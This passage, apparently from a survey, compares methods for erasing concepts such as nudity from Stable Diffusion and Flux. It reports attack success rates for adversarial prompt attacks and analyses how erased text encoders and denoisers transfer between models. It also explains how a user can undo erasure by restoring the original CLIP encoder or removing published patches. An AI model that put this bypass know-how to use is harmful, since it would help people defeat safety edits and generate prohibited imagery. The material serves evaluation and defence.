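Lee and colleagues ran a wider comparison on nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows three of their attacks. For Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion they used fixed sets of prompts, and for UnlearnDiffAtk they adapted the prompts to each edited model. The Ring-A-Bell column shows results for the shortest of its three prompt lengths.

| Method | Component | Ring-A-Bell (%) | MMA-Diffusion (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | FID |
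|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 95.79 | 67.90 | 78.17 | – |
| ESD | denoiser | 78.95 | 57.40 | 74.65 | 3.91 |
| Concept ablation | denoiser | 52.63 | 7.00 | 42.96 | 9.03 |
| SalUn | selected denoiser weights | 0.00 | 0.90 | 9.80 | 11.33 |
| EraseDiff | denoiser | 2.11 | 4.10 | 18.31 | 8.38 |
| ScissorHands | selected denoiser weights | 11.58 | 1.70 | 23.24 | 10.76 |
| UCE | key and value projections | 6.32 | 11.60 | 35.21 | 9.77 |
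| RECE | key and value projections | 1.05 | 0.40 | 21.83 | 29.65 |
| MACE | key and value projections | 3.16 | 1.60 | 41.03 | 12.32 |
| Diff-QuickFix | text encoder, first block | 6.32 | 21.20 | 53.52 | 6.96 |
| HiRM-R | text encoder, first block | 0.00 | 8.00 | 22.54 | 8.05 |
| HiRM-S | text encoder, first block | 1.05 | 3.30 | 19.01 | 6.75 |

The choice of component predicts little about resistance to adversarial prompts. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, attack success rates range from 19% to 54% for the encoder methods, 22% to 41% for the key and value methods, and 10% to 75% for the other denoiser methods. HiRM-S has the best balance of resistance and FID, but it is Lee and colleagues' own method, and AdvUnlearn and Receler are not in the table. Most methods also look safer on fixed prompt sets than under the adapted attack. Diff-QuickFix, for example, goes from 6.32% on fixed prompts to 53.52%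 under UnlearnDiffAtk.

To check whether the nudity detector had skewed the ranking, Lee and colleagues had a multimodal language model rate the Ring-A-Bell images for safety from 1 to 5. The order changed only slightly. HiRM-R averaged 4.88, SalUn 4.85 and RECE 4.73, while ESD averaged 1.43, barely above the unedited model's 1.18.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same attack. These are the published UnlearnDiffAtk results for nudity, in percent:

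| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.24 | 66.20 | 74.65 |
| UCE | 79.58 | 79.58 | 35.21 |
| Concept ablation | – | 65.49 | 42.96 |
| RECE | – | 65.49 | 21.83 |
| SalUn | 11.27 | – | 9.80 |

Lee and colleagues retrained the other methods to erase nine terms related to nudity, which probably explains most of the differences for UCE and RECE. RECE's rate fell by two thirds with the longer list, but its FID rose from 2.82 in Gong and colleagues' tests to 29.65. The developer's choice of words can therefore make the same edit to the same matrices look more robust but also more damaging to image quality.

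The ESD rows also don't show whether ESD-x or ESD-u is more robust. Gong and colleagues used ESD-u for nudity and ESD-x for styles. Zhang and colleagues say only that they trained the U-Net, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues name the variant in their nudity tests.

### Tests that vary only the text

UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and even CCE all reach the model through the text encoder. An edited encoder processes all their inputs and can learn to map a wide range of them to harmless vectors. An edited denoiser receives whatever vectors the original encoder produces and has to handle them at every sampling step, for every partly finished image. This difference may be why adversarial training worked better on the encoder. It gives the encoder an advantage when users can only type prompts.

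The advantage disappears if someone bypasses the edited encoder. The denoiser's weights are unchanged, so text vectors from the original CLIP encoder, which is public, still produce the original images without any search. The edits that RECE and SalUn make to the denoiser survive an encoder swap. Receler's erasers are separate modules, so a user who has the files could remove them too.

Erasing a concept in the encoder works better than this argument suggests in tests that interfere with the image instead of the prompt. In the completion test on objects and styles, HiRM-S scored 9.4%, which was better than RECE's 36.5%, UCE's 42.7% and ESD's results. Lee and colleagues also report a test that adds noise to the partly finished image, in which HiRM-S scored 7.0%, RECE 13.0%, UCE 21.9% and ESD-x 30.7%.

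STEREO, a denoiser method that collects strong adversarial prompts and then trains against them, did better than HiRM-S on both, with 3.2% and 1.1%. But its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.8%, about 28 points below HiRM-S's.

In both tests the prompt still passes through the edited encoder, so the text-free probe that Xiang and colleagues used on Van Gogh's style would be a harder test of an encoder edit. An edited encoder with an unedited denoiser would probably score close to the unedited model's 76% on that probe, unless the edit also changed the vectors for an empty prompt. Running the probe on both versions of AdvUnlearn would show how much of the encoder's advantage depends on attacks that use text.

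A well-protected encoder edit resists typed prompts well, which is what matters for a hosted service. If people can download the model, no choice of component is enough, because further training can restore erased concepts.

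## Can an erased component be reused in another model?

An erased text encoder can suppress a concept in other models that use the same encoder, without further training, but the protection is often weaker there. An encoder trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked just as well in version 1.5, but it reduced attack success by only a third to a half in two community models. Edits to the denoiser can also be reused, but only in closely related models. A drawback of easily installed components is that they are also easy to remove.

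### Which models can share a component

Weights from one model work in another only if the layers have the same shapes and both models use the weights in the same way. An edited text encoder needs a denoiser that was trained to use that encoder's vectors. Edits to a denoiser should go into a model derived from the one the developer edited, because two U-Nets trained separately can have identical shapes and still represent a dog with different features.

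Fuchi and Takagi argue that these conditions favor the text encoder, because few encoders are in use and people who fine-tune community models often keep the encoder fixed. They did not test this by moving their own encoder to another model.

Stable Diffusion 1.x uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its text encoder. The open models that share this encoder are easier to sort by family than to count, because anyone can publish a new version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

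| Model | Text encoders | What an edited CLIP ViT-L/14 would change |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and most of their descendants | CLIP ViT-L/14 | every text vector |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | a larger CLIP | nothing, because it doesn't fit |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L/14 and a larger CLIP | 768 of the 2,048 numbers in each text vector |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP and T5 | part of the CLIP vectors, none of the T5 vectors |
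| Flux.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5 | the single vector for the whole prompt |
| DeepFloyd and PixArt-α | T5 | nothing |

An edited encoder therefore supplies all of the text input only in the first row. In SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, at least one unedited encoder also processes the prompt.

### AdvUnlearn's encoder in three other models

Zhang and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to train the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase nudity, then put that encoder, unchanged, into version 1.5 and two community models, DreamShaper and Protogen. They ran UnlearnDiffAtk on each model with its own encoder and with the transferred one.

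| Model | Attack success, own encoder (%) | Attack success, erased encoder (%) | FID, own encoder | FID, erased encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100 | 21.13 | 16.70 | 19.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74 | 16.20 | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14 | 61.27 | 23.01 | 27.40 |
| Protogen | 83.10 | 42.96 | 20.63 | 24.47 |

The encoder was no less effective in version 1.5. The rate was slightly lower there, at 16.20% rather than 21.13%, but the difference is probably chance. Both figures are consistent with a test of 142 prompts and, if so, they differ by only seven prompts.

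The community models got less protection and lost more image quality. In DreamShaper, the attack still succeeded 61.27% of the time, and FID rose by 4.39, compared with 2.64 in the encoder's original model. ESD, which Zhang and colleagues trained directly on Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net, left a success rate of 73.24%. The transferred encoder was therefore still useful in DreamShaper, but a developer who relied on the 21.13% success rate from the original test would badly overestimate its effect. CLIP scores fell by about 0.02 in all four models.

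Zhang and colleagues attribute the good result in version 1.5 to its similarity to version 1.4, which is plausible because both continue from the version 1.2 checkpoint. However, they did not measure how far each model's weights had moved, so the evidence linking distance to protection is an informal ranking of three models.

### Why the protection weakens

AdvUnlearn trains the encoder by running the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checking what it predicts. The finished encoder replaces a risky text vector $c$ with some other vector $c'$ that this particular denoiser treats as harmless. In a descendant model, fine-tuning has changed a key or value matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta$, so the layer's output is

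$$(W+\Delta)\,c' = Wc' + \Delta c'.$$

Training checked the effect of $Wc'$ but not that of $\Delta c'$, which can bring back some of the concept.

For example, suppose that text vectors had only two numbers and that a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 measured the concept with the weights $(1,-1)$. The original vector $c=(1,0)$ would score 1. The edited encoder's vector $c'=(0.5,0.5)$ would score $0.5-0.5=0$. If fine-tuning moved the weights to $(1.2,-0.8)$, the same edited vector would score $0.6-0.4=0.2$. With the weights at $(1.01,-0.99)$, as we might expect in a closely related model, it would score only 0.01.

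An encoder that maps the target to the vector of an ordinary word should transfer more reliably. If $c'$ is the vector for "painting", any model that shares the encoder will draw whatever it normally draws for "painting", so the result still depends on the receiving model. In Farashah and colleagues' bound for TEA, the gap in nudity rates between prompts about nudity and harmless prompts depends on the encoder and transfers with it, but the rate for harmless prompts depends on the denoiser. With a gap of 5 percentage points, the limit for prompts about nudity is 6% in a model that produces nudity for 1% of harmless prompts, and 25% in a model that does so for 20%.

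Another possible reason DreamShaper and Protogen are less protected is that some community developers fine-tune the text encoder along with the U-Net. Installing an erased encoder in such a model also discards the developer's changes, which could explain part of the rise in FID.

### Models customized with a LoRA

Many people customize a model with a LoRA instead of publishing a new version. Lee and colleagues tested HiRM's encoder with U-Nets that had a LoRA to improve the look of the images. They erased "dog" or "frog" and generated images from prompts such as "An image of beautiful cat". For comparison, they erased the same concepts from the U-Net with UCE and MACE, then added the LoRA to the edited weights.

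HiRM's encoder removed the dog but kept the park behind it, and cats and lakes looked much as before. Diff-QuickFix, the other encoder method in the test, also kept working. UCE removed the dog but changed the cat's pose, and MACE removed both the dog and the cat. One reason may be that the LoRA's developers fitted it to the original U-Net, whose weights UCE and MACE change. The evidence is a handful of sample images without scores. It is also unclear how much of the damage the LoRA caused, because UCE and MACE sometimes harm neighboring concepts without one.

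### HiRM's encoder in Flux

Flux is a much harder case because its denoiser shares no weights with Stable Diffusion's U-Net. But Flux does use CLIP ViT-L/14, so Lee and colleagues could install HiRM-R's encoder in Flux.1 [dev] without training anything on Flux. They compared the encoder with Diff-QuickFix's and with four methods that edit Flux itself.

| Method | What it edits | Ring-A-Bell (%) | MMA-Diffusion (%) | I2P (%) | CLIP score on COCO |
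|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Flux | – | 88.42 | 25.40 | 4.49 | 0.308 |
| Concept ablation | Flux's denoiser | 11.58 | 3.20 | 1.83 | 0.302 |
| EraseAnything | Flux's denoiser | 29.47 | 6.60 | 2.64 | 0.305 |
| ESD | Flux's denoiser | 41.05 | 7.10 | 2.93 | 0.307 |
| UCE | Flux's denoiser | 65.26 | 9.30 | 3.27 | 0.309 |
| HiRM-R | CLIP encoder only | 37.89 | 9.70 | 3.23 | 0.308 |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP encoder only | 57.89 | 12.20 | 4.44 | 0.306 |

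The Ring-A-Bell column covers only the shortest of three prompt lengths, which makes HiRM-R look slightly better than it would across all three. ESD did worse than HiRM-R on the shortest prompts but better on both longer sets, with 32.63% for ESD against 44.21% for HiRM-R on the longest. Overall, the borrowed encoder was somewhat weaker than ESD and far weaker than concept ablation, but its images stayed closest to the original. Lee and colleagues noticed that ESD, concept ablation and EraseAnything often shifted the background and composition, while HiRM-R mostly kept them.

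The encoder was much less effective in Flux than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where HiRM-R reduced the success rate of the same Ring-A-Bell attack from 95.79% to zero. On the ordinary I2P prompts, the share of images with nudity fell by about 95% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 17.80% to 0.96%, but by only 28% in Flux.

Diff-QuickFix transferred even less well and had almost no effect on I2P. Lee and colleagues conclude that transferring well is a strength of HiRM, not of encoder edits in general. The way Flux uses CLIP may explain the difference between the two methods. Flux takes only one vector from CLIP, the one at the end marker. HiRM trains the last block's output at every position, so it changes that vector directly. Diff-QuickFix redirects the last token of a name in the first block, and the change has to reach the end marker through eleven unedited blocks. But Diff-QuickFix was also the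 weaker method against nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the move to Flux may not account for all of the difference.

### What the unedited T5 encoder lets through

Flux gets its whole sequence of text vectors from T5, so using a CLIP encoder edited by HiRM leaves that sequence unchanged. A plainly worded request for nudity therefore still reaches the image tokens through joint attention. The edited CLIP vector can only adjust the features inside the transformer blocks.

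The results are consistent with this explanation. HiRM-R helped least on I2P prompts, which are ordinary sentences that T5 should understand well. It helped more on Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts, which come from automated searches that target the text encoders of older models and can look like gibberish.

Lee and colleagues did not test T5 separately, so its contribution is unknown. Flux accepts a different prompt for each encoder, so a researcher could estimate it by giving CLIP an empty prompt and T5 the original one. The amount of nudity that remained would be roughly the minimum that any edit to CLIP alone could achieve. Lee and colleagues also report Flux results only for nudity. T5 may matter more for a painter's name, which it passes on in several vectors, or less if the style depends mainly on CLIP's single vector for the whole prompt.

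### Pairing an erased encoder with an erased denoiser

A developer can close the gap by erasing the concept in both the encoder and the denoiser. Lee and colleagues did this by adding HiRM-R's encoder to three versions of Flux with edited denoisers.

| Denoiser edit | Ring-A-Bell, alone (%) | Ring-A-Bell, with HiRM-R (%) | I2P, alone (%) | I2P, with HiRM-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.05 | 12.63 | 2.93 | 2.51 |
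| Concept ablation | 11.58 | 3.16 | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| EraseAnything | 29.47 | 3.16 | 2.64 | 1.57 |

CLIP scores on COCO captions fell by at most 0.001. Only concept ablation against MMA-Diffusion got worse, with the rate rising from 3.20% to 4.40%.

Lee and colleagues call the effect synergistic, and a rough calculation supports them. With ESD alone, the attack succeeded 46% as often as on unedited Flux, and with HiRM-R alone, it succeeded 43% as often. If the two edits worked independently, the attack would succeed about 20% as often with both, which is a success rate of 17.6%. The measured rate is lower, at 12.63%. For EraseAnything, the same calculation predicts 12.6%, and the measured rate is 3.16%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 95 prompts, so the gap is about five prompts for ESD and nine for EraseAnything.

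The pairing makes sense because each method covers a route from the prompt to the image that the other leaves open. EraseAnything trains matrices that act on the text tokens, which in Flux come from T5, while HiRM changes the vector from CLIP.

The two components in a pair can also erase different concepts. On Stable Diffusion, Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-S, trained against nudity, with a U-Net from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities. The pair resisted attacks on nudity about as well as HiRM-S alone, and it drew the erased celebrities recognizably in 3.64% of cases, compared with 3.46% for SPEED alone. However, accuracy on the celebrities it was supposed to keep fell from 88.48% to 79.30%. That is a substantial drop from adding an edit that didn't target celebrities, though Lee and colleagues describe it as marginal.

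### Moving an edit to the denoiser

The simplest way to move a denoiser edit is to subtract the original weights from the edited ones and add the difference to another model. This works exactly only if the other model handles the target as the original did. Take a closed-form edit $D$ that redirects the text vector $c$ to the output of a substitute $c_*$, so that $Dc = W(c_*-c)$. In a descendant with the matrix $W+\Delta$, the moved edit gives

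$$(W+\Delta+D)\,c = Wc_* + \Delta c.$$

The ideal result would be $(W+\Delta)c_*$, so the error is $\Delta(c-c_*)$, the difference between what fine-tuning added to the target and what it added to the substitute. If the original model contributed one unit of the concept and a community model contributes 1.4, the transferred edit removes one unit and leaves 0.4. The edit therefore works worst on a model fine-tuned on the concept being erased.

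For UCE, running the edit again on the new model is better than reusing the erased component, since the edit took ten minutes in Fuchi and Takagi's comparison. Reuse matters more for slower methods.

SPM is one of those. It took two and a half hours in the same comparison, and its developers designed it to move. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, leave the original weights alone and attach two vectors to each chosen layer. For a layer with input $x$ and weights $\widetilde W$, and with several patches installed, the output is

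$$y = \widetilde W x + \sum_{c}\gamma_c\,\big(v_{reg,c}^{T}\,x\big)\,v_{sig,c}.$$

The vector $v_{reg}$ measures how strongly the input contains the concept $c$, and $v_{sig}$ is the correction that the patch adds in proportion to that measurement. The sum does not include the original model's weights, so the same pair of vectors can be used with any $\widetilde W$ of the same dimensions. Each patch adds about 0.05% to the model's size, or roughly half a million weights.

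The factor $\gamma_c$ depends on the prompt and weakens patches when their concept is absent. It is the larger of two numbers: the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. For a long sentence ending in "in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is only 0.46, but both tokens appear, so the patch works at full strength. The rule would also wrongly run the Van Gogh patch at half strength or more for a prompt about a delivery van, which contains one of the two tokens. If a prompt describes the style without naming the painter, $\gamma_c$ depends on the similarity alone.

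Lyu and colleagues experimented with seven diffusion models and report that their patches work on most other models without retuning. The reported speedup of over 160 times assumes that a developer wants to erase the concept from all the derivatives at once. This helps someone who maintains many versions of one model, but it does not extend to new architectures, because a patch for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has the wrong dimensions for SDXL or Flux.

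A patch also can't be expected to protect a new model better than it protected the original. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack still recovered nudity in 91.55% of cases after SPM had been applied, Van Gogh's style in 88% and churches in 94%. SPM barely changed image quality, so its patches seem unlikely to do much harm to other models' images, but they also seem too weak to stop a determined user.

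### Swapping the original part back

The main objection to portable erasure is that anyone who downloads the model can undo it by putting the public CLIP encoder back. Users can also remove SPM's patches by leaving them out. If the developer has merged the patches into the weights, users can subtract them, because Lyu and colleagues publish their trained patches.

Erasing a concept from the denoiser instead of the encoder doesn't always make it harder to restore. The original U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public too, so a user can swap it back in just as easily. The choice matters when a developer trains a new denoiser and erases a concept before releasing it. A user can undo an erasure in a standard encoder by downloading the original, but has to retrain the concept if the erasure is in the denoiser, because its original weights were never public.

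Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for "provider- or platform-controlled deployments", where users can send prompts but can't replace files. Portability is an advantage there, because a platform that hosts hundreds of models descended from Stable Diffusion 1.5 could give them all the same erased encoder. The DreamShaper result means that the platform would still have to test each model.

Pairing an edited text encoder with an edited denoiser gives partial protection when people can download the weights. If a user restores the original CLIP encoder in the Flux model that combines ESD with HiRM-R, the denoiser is still edited, so the Ring-A-Bell success rate should return to ESD's 41.05%, not to the 88.42% of unedited Flux.

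A developer could also try to make the original encoder incompatible. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, this would mean multiplying the edited encoder's output by an invertible matrix $A$ and every key and value matrix by $A^{-1}$. The two cancel for the edited encoder, but vectors from the original encoder would produce nonsense. This protection is weak because the edited and original encoders give nearly the same vectors for harmless prompts, apart from the factor $A$, so a user could run both on a few dozen sentences and solve for $A$. The transformed encoder would also no longer fit any other model, which removes the reason for editing the encoder.
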